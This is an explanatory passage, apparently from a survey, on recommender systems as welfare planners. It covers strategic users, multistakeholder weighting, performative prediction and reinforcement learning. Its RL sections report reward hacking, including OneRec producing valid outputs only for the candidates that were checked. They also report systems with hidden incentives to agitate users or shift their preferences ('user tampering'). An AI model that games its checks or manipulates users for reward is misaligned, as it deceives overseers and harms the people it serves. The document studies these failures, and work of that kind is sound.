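A planner who has chosen a welfare function still needs to know how much each person benefits, and each person knows more about that than the planner does. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, distinguishes this problem from statistical uncertainty. A larger sample reduces the error from observing only some of the data, but people with a reason to hide information will still hide it unless the planner changes their incentives. In one of Jordan's examples, a buyer who cannot judge the quality of products offers sellers a menu of contracts under which a seller with a bad product can expect no profit.

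Users can have reasons to mislead a system even when it is designed to help them. Suppose a user sees a cat video worth 1 unit of enjoyment, but believes that clicking will fill the next ten places in the feed with cat videos worth 0.2 each, instead of a mixture of videos worth 0.5 each. Clicking would gain 1 unit now and lose 3 later, so the user scrolls past. The system then records a lack of interest in a video the user would have enjoyed.

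Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no new information. The software picked songs at random for everybody, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

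People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as people who believed that listening time mattered, though some may have treated the information as a request. A second comparison gives better evidence of planning. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Almost every measure of behaviour differed between the two groups. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants reported steering their feeds in everyday life, some by ignoring content they liked, browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

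Boutilier and colleagues had expected little strategic behaviour from users, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as strategic. They would not use the word for someone who plays a song only to get more by the same artist, as long as that person trusts the recommender to act in their interest. Either way, the behaviour complicates a planner's estimates, because clicks recorded under one algorithm may not show what people would do under another.

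Users who steer their recommendations by choosing what to click can also help the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a user who avoids clicking on some comedy videos they enjoy because the clicks would lead the platform to recommend the wrong kind of content. Both end up better off than if the user had clicked on everything they enjoyed. Users and platforms often share an interest in good recommendations, so users who steer may be correcting the system's mistakes.

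Creators are more likely to conflict with the planner. A planner that wants to keep creators on the platform might ask how large an audience each one needs. In the earlier eight-user example, if Ana claimed to need five viewers instead of four, the planner would conclude that it could not keep both her and Ben. Boutilier and colleagues point out that exaggerating is risky for the creator, since the planner may decide that a demanding creator is not worth keeping. A creator may also refuse a request to change topic, hoping the platform will ask a competitor instead.

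### Several goals in one score

The usual practical response to conflicting interests is to put them all into the ranking score:

score = w_1 × benefit to the user + w_2 × benefit to the creator + w_3 × benefit to third parties

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) calls a system of this general kind a *multistakeholder* recommender. Its scores reflect more than the user's predicted preferences, so it may rank an item above one the user would like more. The weights determine how much one party can lose for another to gain. If the user's weight, w_1, is 1 and the third parties' weight, w_3, is 2, the system will accept a loss of up to 2 units to the user in exchange for a gain of 1 unit to third parties.

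Changing the weights is simple, but a weighted sum cannot produce every reasonable compromise. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Benefit to users | Benefit to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on users and 1 − w the weight on third parties. Policy A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so no choice of w selects C, even though C is the only policy that gives both groups anything. The platform could alternate between A and B, which would give each group an average of 5. That works for a small inconvenience but not for a harm that people cannot recover from.

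A platform can select C by setting a minimum instead of a weight, for example by maximising the benefit to users while requiring that third parties get at least 3. Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that such methods become exponentially more complex as the number of constraints grows, so they poorly suit systems with many parties. They also note that most research on ranking with several goals has balanced the goals of one person, such as accuracy and variety for the user. That kind of balance is easier to justify, because the person who loses on one goal also gains on another.

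### Harms outside the score

A formula can weigh only effects that the platform measures. If the platform leaves out an effect, such as noise on quiet streets in the navigation example, it in effect gives it a weight of zero, however carefully it sets the other weights.

Users' own accounts of what they want also leave out some effects. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of two groups that never see each other's views on an important public issue. Each user may be satisfied with their feed, even though the separation makes public debate harder. A planner can add a penalty when the groups' feeds have too little in common. Boutilier and colleagues think a simple measure of overlap would be more practical than a model of the long-term harm to each user. But the planner first has to decide that the separation is harmful, because two groups that listen to different genres of music may be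 just as separate and few people would object.

A platform that uses a simple measure in place of something it cares about also has to allow for the measure becoming less reliable. This problem, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, comes partly from selection. Suppose the recorded signal for each item is its true value plus a random error, and the value and error both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Items with a signal 3 units above average then have a true value only 1.5 units above average, on average, because items with very high signals tend to have large positive errors. The gap between signal and value grows as the system selects more strictly for the signal.

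People can weaken the measure further by learning to raise the signal without improving the work, for example through fake reviews or organised campaigns to promote a musician. If this raises the variance of the error to 3, the same signal of 3 indicates an average value only 0.75 above the norm.

However, a signal does not always get worse when people know it is used. When Cen and colleagues told participants that likes counted, the participants gave more likes and dislikes, but the extra ones may have expressed real preferences they would otherwise not have shared. The effect depends on people's motives, since listeners who want better recommendations have a reason to make likes more informative, whereas creators seeking exposure have a reason to inflate them.

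### Several platforms learning at once

A planner that controls one platform doesn't control everything its users see. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to several learners whose models all affect the same population. In one example, several mapping apps forecast travel times, and the routes drivers choose in response determine how long the trips take.

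Two kinds of equilibrium are possible. At a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each platform's model is the best fit to the data that all the platforms' models currently produce. At a *Nash equilibrium*, no platform could do better by changing only its own model, even after accounting for how people would respond.

The earlier example of a platform that promotes one category of video shows the difference. Suppose there are now two such platforms, and promotion by one makes the other's viewers less keen. The response on the first platform is

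z_1 = 1 + 0.25t_1 − 0.25t_2

where t_1 and t_2 are the two promotion levels. The second platform's response has the same form with the roles exchanged. Each platform's payoff is still t·z − t²/2.

| How the platforms choose | Promotion level of each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current data until nothing changes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Allow for their own influence on viewers | 1.33 | 0.44 |

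A platform that understood its influence would gain by promoting more if its rival stayed at 1. When both promote more, their effects on viewers cancel out and the extra promotion only lowers both payoffs, so better knowledge of users leaves both platforms worse off. The stable point in this example also gives the platforms their highest combined payoff, but that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Neither payoff includes the welfare of viewers.

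Narang and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable equilibrium if people's responses are weak enough. For one platform, the ratio εβ/γ must be below 1. For several, the square root of the sum of their squared ratios must be below 1. If each platform's ratio is 0.5, three platforms meet the condition (0.87), but four do not (exactly 1).

These conditions are hard to check in practice. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, point out that platforms usually don't know how the data would respond to models they haven't tried. Platforms need that knowledge to verify a Nash equilibrium, but they can verify a stable equilibrium by retraining and seeing whether anything changes. Zhong and colleagues propose a method that estimates how strongly the data respond during retraining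 and adjusts each platform's loss function until the process converges, so the platforms reach stability partly by changing what they optimise.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the limit on how strongly people may respond. Their result covers *no-regret* learners. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss the best single model would have had on the same data, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a platform picks at random among all the models such a learner has used, the mixture is approximately stable, with an error of at most the average regret. The same holds for any number of platforms if each uses a no-regret method.

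In the earlier example, retraining on only the latest outcome made the predictions alternate forever between 0 and 1. If the learner trains on all past outcomes instead, its predictions after the first 0 and 1 are 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach one half. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, so every later prediction is wrong by about a half. The prediction of one half is stable because no other fixed prediction would have done better on those outcomes.

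Farina and Perdomo also proved a version for data that depend on every model a platform has used, which is more realistic for users with memories. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the models may keep changing, as they do in the example of the fan and the trendsetter. The comparison also holds the data fixed, so it doesn't account for what people would have done under a different model. Most known no-regret methods require losses with a simpler shape than those of large neural networks. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, stable models have the highest possible loss once the data's response is counted. A stable result can therefore be bad for the platforms, their users or both.

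### The case for a planner

None of this shows that ranking for each user separately is better than planning for everybody together. Suppose a planner publishes a social welfare function W and has an accurate model of how users, creators and third parties respond. The planner chooses everyone's recommendations jointly to maximise

W(V_1, …, V_n)

where each V is one person's outcome. The list of recommendations that per-user ranking would produce is one of the lists the planner can choose. The planner's best list therefore scores at least as high on W, and it scores higher whenever an effect on others makes a different list better.

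An imperfect model can still improve on per-user ranking. If the model's estimate of W is wrong by at most e for every list, the true W of the list it scores highest is at most 2e below that of the best list. In the restaurant example, the joint plan beat per-user ranking by 0.8, so a planner whose estimates were wrong by less than 0.4 would still be certain to do better. Larger systems have more interactions to model, so the errors are likely to grow, but the possible gains may grow too.

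There is also a reply to each of the four arguments against a planner. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a planner who can compare people's gains, and per-user ranking also relies on weights, giving full weight to the user who receives the recommendation and none to anyone else, without anyone having to defend that choice. The fan and the trendsetter show that users' adjustments may not maximise anything, but the planner only has to predict where those adjustments lead. Users who steer their feeds distort the data for per-user ranking just as much, and Boutilier and colleagues suggest that users would have less reason to manipulate a system that asked them directly about their preferences and explained its recommendations. Both methods leave out unmeasured harms, but a planner's formula has a place for them once somebody finds a way to measure them.

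This argument for joint planning is strong where the people affected are known, the goal is fairly uncontroversial and the responses are predictable. School places and job vacancies come closer to meeting these conditions than a social media feed does. A school has a fixed number of places, and rejected applicants are easy to count. Nobody has a comparable measure of how one person's feed affects their friends' opinions over several years. A planner who relied on a poor model of that effect could do more harm than one who ignored it, because an error in a joint plan can affect every user at once.

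### Theorems, practical limits and the right to choose

The results of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite and the test for a potential are theorems, so more data or faster computers won't change them. But they don't prove that no platform can optimise for a whole network. Arrow's theorem rules out a fully satisfactory way to combine people's preferences using only their rankings, and the test for a potential shows that some groups' behaviour does not reveal a shared objective. A planner can still declare an objective of its own.

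Private information, missing measurements, unreliable proxies and the computing power needed for joint plans are practical limits. They vary in size between systems, and better incentives, surveys and models can reduce them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no voting rule can remove the reason to misreport in every case, but experiments like the one with the music player have to measure how often people misreport.

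Choosing the weights is a different kind of problem, because the planner trades one person's benefit for another's. Boutilier and colleagues note that those affected may reject the trade-offs, and ask who should help shape the welfare function and who should make the final decision. They also show that reasonable goals can conflict. Spreading exposure evenly among creators seems fair, but one well-funded creator may make something that ten with a tenth of the budget each could not, and communities can form around a few very popular works.

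Even if a platform's owners knew every consequence of every policy, they would still have to choose between maximising the total benefit and doing the most for the worst-off group. At present the owners make that choice, usually by setting the weights in a ranking formula. Users can object by complaining or leaving. People who live on a street that a navigation app has filled with traffic may not use the app, in which case they cannot object by leaving it.

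## Why reinforcement learning is fragile inside the loop

Some of a recommendation's effects on a platform's objective appear only later. Reinforcement learning (RL), which maximises total reward over time, can count delayed effects that a system ranking one request at a time leaves out. In *UNEX-RL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou explain that watch time over a whole visit and users' decisions to return depend on everything the platform showed them, and are hard to trace to any single video.

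RL describes a problem in five terms:

- The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as a user's mood and habits.
- An *action* is a choice the system can make, such as which video to show.
- The *reward* is the number the system receives after an action, such as minutes watched.
- The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state.
- The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

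The system looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where r_0 is the reward now, r_1 the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, as in ordinary ranking.

### A calm user and an agitated one

Suppose a calm user gives a reward of 1 at every step of balanced content. Provocative content earns only 0.5 the first time, but it leaves the user agitated, and an agitated user gives 2 at every later step of provocative content. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

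- Balanced: 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10
- Provocative: 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.5

A system that looks only one step ahead shows balanced content, because 1 is more than 0.5. An RL system with a discount factor γ of 0.9 provokes the user. Delaying provocation doesn't help, because one step of balanced content followed by provocation is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.5 = 17.65, less than the 18.5 from provoking immediately. The two totals are equal when γ is 1/3, so the choice of γ, which looks like a technical setting, determines how the system treats the user.

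Now suppose each agitated step costs other people 1.5, perhaps because the user picks fights with them.

| Policy | Reward from this user | Cost to other people | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Provocative | 18.5 | 13.5 | 5 |

Provoking users can also hurt the platform by its own measure. If the people harmed are also users, and they engage less as a result, provoking everyone brings in 5 per user instead of 10. Yet provoking any one user adds 8.5 to that user's own total. A system that treats each user as a separate problem would attribute the loss to outside conditions and keep provoking users.

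In this example the system knows the rewards and can see the user's state. Real platforms have to learn both from imperfect data.

### Learning from another policy's records

Trying out actions on live users is risky, so platforms mostly train on logs from an earlier policy. They can use inverse-propensity weighting, which reweights each logged choice by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make it. Over a sequence of choices, however, these weights multiply. Suppose the old policy showed provocative content at random half the time, and the new one would show it 90% of the time. Ten provocative steps in a row appear in about one logged sequence in 1,024, and each such sequence gets a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357. A few users' behaviour can then dominate the estimate of the new policy's performance.

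Random choices in the log do not fully solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a shop whose customers get used to discounts and buy less when the next one is smaller. The best of six pricing policies offered no discounts. When Rawat estimated each policy's long-run value from 500 logged sequences of random discounts, one standard method produced a ranking unrelated to the true one (a correlation of −0.04). The random discounts had kept customers used to discounts, so the log contained almost no data on the conditions that would hold 75% of the time under the best policy. Using logs from a mixture of seven past policies raised the correlation to 0.70.

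A log of users who occasionally see a provocative video contains little evidence about users who have been agitated for months. The platform needs records of both the actions a new policy would take and the states it would lead to.

YouTube described the best-known live system that learns from logs in 2019. By Rawat's account, it was one of several components that nominated candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, and a separate model then ranked them. When it learned from a logged choice, it multiplied the usual update by

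(π / β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1)

Here π is the probability that the new policy picks the video, β is the probability under the old policies, and K is the number of videos the new policy nominates. The first part corrects for the old policies showing some videos more often than others. The second part stops the system from concentrating probability on one video. When K is 16, the second part is about 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.001 and almost zero for one with a probability of 0.5.

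YouTube capped the ratio π/β at about 20 so that rare records could not dominate. When engineers raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Correcting for the old policies nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks but did not significantly change watch time. The second part of the formula raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

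The correction adjusts for which video the old policies chose, but not for how often the new policy would lead users into each state. YouTube also published no comparison of discount factors. The gains may therefore have come entirely from better use of the logs rather than from counting delayed effects.

### Users whose state the system cannot see

A platform records users' clicks but not their moods. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes satisfaction and preference as hidden features that recommendations change over time.

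If the system cannot tell calm users from agitated ones, it averages their rewards together. Suppose 80% of the provocative videos in the log went to agitated users and 20% to calm ones. Their average reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, while balanced content, which went to calm users, averages 1. Even a system with a discount factor of 0, which ignores future rewards, would then show provocative content to calm users, so it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Showing this content makes more users agitated, which raises its average reward towards 2.

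Using a longer history of each user's behaviour helps the system infer the hidden state, but it also creates many more possible histories, with less data about each.

### Other users change the problem

Most RL methods assume that the rules linking actions, states and rewards stay the same. An environment is *non-stationary* if those rules change while the system is still learning them, which happens when other users adapt.

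In a variation on the example, provocative content loses its novelty as more people see it, so an agitated step is worth 2 − 1.5q, where q is the share of users the policy provokes.

| Share of users provoked | Total from a provoked user | Total from a user shown balanced content |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 18.5 | 10 |
| 63% | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone | 5 | 10 |

In a small test, provoking a user is worth 18.5, so the platform launches the policy to everyone, and the value falls to 5. After retraining on the new data, the system provokes nobody, which makes provocation look valuable again. The policy would alternate forever between provoking everyone and provoking nobody.

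Learners inside one platform can disrupt each other in the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave each stage of a recommender, from finding candidates to the final ranking, its own RL policy. When an early stage changed what it passed on, the later stages received candidates that their training records did not describe. The researchers solved this by rerunning the whole chain during training, so that each stage learned from the current output of the stages before it. In a live test, usage time was 0.558% higher than with a single RL policy. This method does not extend to users, because a platform cannot rerun their behaviour as it can its own software.

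*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal et al., 2022) extends performative prediction to reinforcement learning. In its framework, the policy affects both the rewards and the *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from one state to another. Let M(π) be the environment that policy π produces, and V(π, M) the policy's value in environment M. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in M(π). It is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, M(π)).

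In the example, the stable policy provokes 63% of users, chosen at random, and brings in 10 per user, the same as provoking nobody. The platform would do best by provoking 31%, which would bring in 11.3 per user.

Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to an approximately stable policy under two conditions. Rewards and transition probabilities must change smoothly, and not too strongly, when the policy changes. The platform must also add *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the policy from swinging to extremes. If the platform in the example subtracts a penalty of 10q² when it chooses q, the share it provokes goes from 0 to 43%, 14%, 33% and 20%, and settles at 25%. The penalty stops the alternation by changing what the platform optimises, so the policy settles far from 63%. The result is near the platform's best share only because of the numbers chosen for this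 example.

Changes in transition probabilities alter what any policy can achieve, a difficulty that ordinary prediction doesn't have. If agitated users upset their friends, a policy that kept someone calm last month may no longer do so.

Later papers have relaxed the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) handles problems with too many states to list in a table, and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that all the earlier work, including extensions to gradually adjusting environments and to several competing learners, pursued stable policies. It looks for a method that reaches the optimal policy instead. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes no assumption about how strongly rewards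 respond to the policy, and finds that stability in RL differs fundamentally from stability in prediction. As in performative prediction, an "optimal" policy in these papers is the best one only for the reward as written.

### Too many combinations of users

A platform could try to avoid the problem of other users by treating everyone as part of one state. If 20 users can each be in 10 states, there are 10^20 combinations. Recording each one once, at a billion per second, would take more than 3,000 years. If there are two choices for each user, there are also about a million joint actions.

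Counting how many users are in each state, instead of tracking each user's state, reduces the number of combinations to about 10 million. This simplification works for a crowd of similar drivers on a road, but it cannot represent friendships, because it treats a change in one user's mood the same whether that user has no followers or a million.

Another option is a neural network, which can estimate values for combinations it has never seen. But Rawat warns that RL generally has no guarantee of finding the best policy when a problem is too large for a table. Training can also settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong, and small software details can determine whether it works at all.

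### Scoring well without doing well

Reinforcement learning needs many rewards, but real users can supply only a limited number of reactions. Platforms therefore often replace real feedback during training with a *reward model*, a learned formula that predicts how good a recommendation is. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure.

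Kuaishou's OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each video has a code of three symbols, and the model generates the code of the video it recommends. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system generates 512 candidates for each of a random 1% of users and scores them with a reward model. Training then makes candidates with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

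After RL training, fewer than half of the codes the model wrote matched a real video. The engineers added a reward for valid codes and at first applied it only to the five candidates the model considered most likely. Those five soon became valid almost every time, but validity across all the candidates rose and then fell, because the reward had taught the model to write valid codes only for the candidates that were checked. When the engineers checked five random candidates instead, overall validity reached 95%.

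The engineers caught this failure because they could look up each code. It is harder to tell whether a recommendation is good. In tests that rewarded only predicted viewing, letting the model learn from its own latest recommendations raised the reward score by 5.61% but time spent in the app by just 0.04%. The report attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking". In a related comparison with Kuaishou's older system, the new model's watch time was 4.61% higher before RL and 5.22% higher after it. The number of videos viewed was already 12.75% lower before RL and was 15.06% lower after it.

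Without filtering of its output, OneRec also gave more exposure to content farms, which post clipped and recycled videos. The engineers lowered the reward for these videos whenever their share passed a limit, which cut their exposure by 9.59% with little effect on watch time. Changing the reward can therefore fix a problem once somebody has noticed and measured it.

Another Kuaishou team decided that reinforcement learning (RL) was too risky. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system for writing notifications that draw people back to the app. Users click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number. The team found in experiments that RL could amplify this bias and lead the model to make false claims about the video.

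The team postponed RL and used the reward model only to choose among notifications written by a model trained on good past examples. Clicks on notifications for public videos rose by 4.026%. Choosing among finished notifications can still favour those with celebrity names, but it does not train the model to invent them.

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests and concludes that higher reward-model scores do not necessarily increase engagement. Its method limits RL updates to cases where the reward model appears reliable.

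### Hidden incentives to change users

A designer might set the discount factor to 0 so that the system gains nothing from agitating the calm user, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why this may not be enough. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a click predictor can improve either by predicting users better or by making users more predictable. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. An incentive to cause a shift is *hidden* if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist.

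They designed two small tests of whether an incentive stays hidden. In the first, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. In the second, the system plays a game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
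|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step, so a system with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. Cooperating in this game is like provoking the calm user, because both give up 0.5 now for a larger reward later.

Simple learning methods passed both tests. Many systems failed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to sacrifice immediate reward scored higher later, so their copies spread, although none of them optimised for future reward. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

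Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Its input did not include its previous move, and it tended to repeat itself, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and looked better than it was. The average of 1.7 for provocative content is misleading for the same reason.

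Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a sacrifice goes to the learner that takes its place. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In one simulation of a news recommender, users became more interested in topics they saw and came back less if they disliked what they got. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The simulation was designed to include these changes, so the result shows only that the choice of training method can make them larger.

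Platforms often do something similar by hand. If a platform tests several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users, it may select a version that changes users, even if engineers trained every version with a discount factor of 0.

A positive discount factor makes the incentive to influence users' preferences explicit. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the term *user tampering* for an RL system's influence on users' preferences in pursuit of later reward. They trace the causal path from a recommendation, through the user's preferences, to later clicks. In their simulation of a media site, Q-learning found a policy that exploited this path. They argue that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in RL would not work against user tampering.

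Sparr's simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views, as one study had found among real social media users. Sparr then trained systems with rewards designed to shift users' political beliefs. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future misuse, not as proof that such misuse is happening or that current systems are capable of it. As with the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the results depend on how strongly recommendations change real people.

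### What live systems have gained

By 2025, Kuaishou's OneRec, which uses RL, handled about a quarter of requests on the company's main app and its Lite version, which the company reports have 400 million daily users. In a week-long test, it increased the time users spent in the main app by 0.54% and in Lite by 1.24%. These results are hard to reconcile with what De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in May 2026, that RL methods for recommendation were promising but "largely experimental" and not yet in wide use.

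Only part of that gain came from RL. The *OneRec Technical Report* shows that the RL-trained model alone roughly matched the older system, with time in the two apps up by 0.01% and 0.06% and likes down by 2.0% and 2.6%. The larger gains appeared when the reward model also picked the best of the model's suggestions. In a direct comparison of OneRec with and without RL, RL increased time in the apps by 0.26% and 0.22%.

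For OneRec-V2, Kuaishou compared a reward model with direct user feedback. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) ranks the time a user spends on a video against the same user's time on videos of similar length. Videos ranked in the top quarter get a reward of 1, videos the user explicitly dislikes get −1, and the rest get 0. The table shows results on the main app relative to the first OneRec.

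| Outcome | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

All three versions also had a new model design, so only the differences between the columns show the effect of the reward. The reward model combined several goals and did much better on comments and shares. Direct feedback, which relied mainly on viewing time, did slightly better on time in the app, but the difference of 0.03 percentage points is well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant.

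Direct feedback can still allow reward hacking, although the report argues otherwise. It removes the reward model's errors, but viewing time is only a sign of what people value. The calm user's rewards were also real, and the system still learned to provoke.

OneRec-V2 also reports live results on learning from another policy's records. Comments on the main app fell by 5.0% when the model learned only from feedback on the older system's recommendations, but rose by 6.4% when its data also included feedback on OneRec's own recommendations. Kuaishou could not recover the probabilities with which its older system had chosen videos, so it left those records uncorrected.

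Rawat reviews other live uses of RL, including notifications at Meta and the promotion of new products on the shopping site Taobao. In most cases, RL controls one narrow part of a system that already works well, and the gains are typically about 1 or 2%. Almost all the cases come from a few very large companies, which have the traffic to make a small gain worthwhile and the records to measure it.

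De Pasquale and colleagues are therefore right that RL is not yet common, but their phrase "largely experimental" understates its use on the largest platforms. The phrase is more accurate if RL means planning for delayed effects on users, which was the reason for wanting it. OneRec's reward model scores one video at a time, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* lists direct optimisation of long-term value as future work. YouTube counted rewards over only four to ten hours. Exceptions include the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on rewards over a whole visit. EcoAgent planned for creators' future satisfaction but ran only in simulation.

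These live gains are mostly in the platforms' own measures, such as time, clicks and comments. A platform that switched the calm user from balanced to provocative content would report a gain of 85%. None of the tests described here measured whether users were glad they had spent the extra time, or what happened to the people around them.

Kuaishou published one result that bears on creators. In a separate test in which OneRec-V2 handled every request for 1% of users, views of new videos without an audience fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the Lite version. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a later variant for Brazil that gives new videos a separate part of the model with its own quota. Compared with a version without these changes, the variant increased the paper's measure of exposure for new videos by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37%. That test compared model designs, so it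 does not show what RL contributed, but it suggests that a platform can protect new videos without giving up engagement.

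## Designs that share the decision or widen what it counts

A platform can deal with effects on other people by letting others help decide what users see, or by counting more people's outcomes in its own decision. Congestion-aware matching counts more outcomes only where places are scarce, and constrained matching does so only for creators who might leave. The table lists four broader designs.

| Design | Who decides | Information it uses |
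|---|---|---|
| User control | Each user, for their own feed | The user's instructions, often combined with past behaviour |
| Ranking by agreement | People from opposing groups, under a rule the platform sets | Ratings, or predictions of them |
| Markets and contracts | Buyers and sellers, by accepting or refusing offers | Private knowledge that affects which offers people accept |
| Control over time | A planner who sets long-run targets | A model of how users and creators respond |

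### When instructions and behaviour conflict

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they want to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Facebook may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". A language model interprets the answers, and Meta says the feed can change within the same session. The system combines these requests with what it infers from likes, comments, views and thousands of other signals.

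Later behaviour can therefore outweigh an instruction. Suppose a feed predicts a user's interest in disaster videos at 0.6 and in local news at 0.4. The user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.3 from those videos' scores, so local news ranks first by 0.4 to 0.3. Then a nearby town floods and the user watches several clips about it. Predicted interest in disaster videos rises to 0.8, so they score 0.5 after the subtraction and return to the top of the feed, although the user never withdrew the request.

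Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, argues that platforms should treat a deliberate correction differently from recorded behaviour, because people also watch videos that frighten them or that they want to check. Asking to see a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and an explicit pause should last for its full term. TikTok's topic settings make a subject appear less often but don't remove it, and Instagram's reset clears the feed but then starts learning from behaviour again. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* describes requests on Threads that expire after three days.

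Trattner proposes testing such controls over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early. This would show whether the controls do what users expect, but not whether they reduce polarisation or improve mental health. The controls also don't help people who never open the settings.

### Feeds that users build or choose

On Bluesky, a decentralised social network, users can replace the standard feed with one that they or someone else built. Two outside tools, SkyFeed and Graze, let people build feeds from rules about keywords, accounts and interactions. These rules give precise control, but users have to turn a wish such as "more thoughtful posts about climate policy" into low-level filters.

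El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system developed at Princeton that uses language models to do this work. It builds a feed in four steps:

1. The user describes the feed, and a language model proposes sources and rules for what to include and exclude.
2. The software collects posts from the chosen accounts, lists, hashtags, searches and other feeds.
3. A language model scores each post against the user's stated preferences.
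4. The software ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in the proportions the user chooses.

The user can inspect and edit the settings. Bonsai does not infer preferences from the user's clicks, so watching flood clips would not override a request. Popularity still depends on other people's behaviour.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new content and filtered out irrelevant or hostile posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Their feedback suggested combining written instructions with engagement data, which could bring back the conflict between the two. A study this small can show that the design is usable, but not how many people would keep using it or how it would affect them.

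Platforms also have a commercial reason to keep engagement ranking as the default. El Malki and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter test in which users with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In Meta's 2020 tests of partly chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A feed built from instructions might hold engagement better than a chronological one, but these figures suggest how much a platform could lose.

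### Why control by recipients need not protect others

Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, describes controls over content, contact with other accounts and time spent. All of these concern the user's own experience. If every driver in the two-road example asked a navigation app for the fastest route, an app that followed those requests would still send them all down the narrow road.

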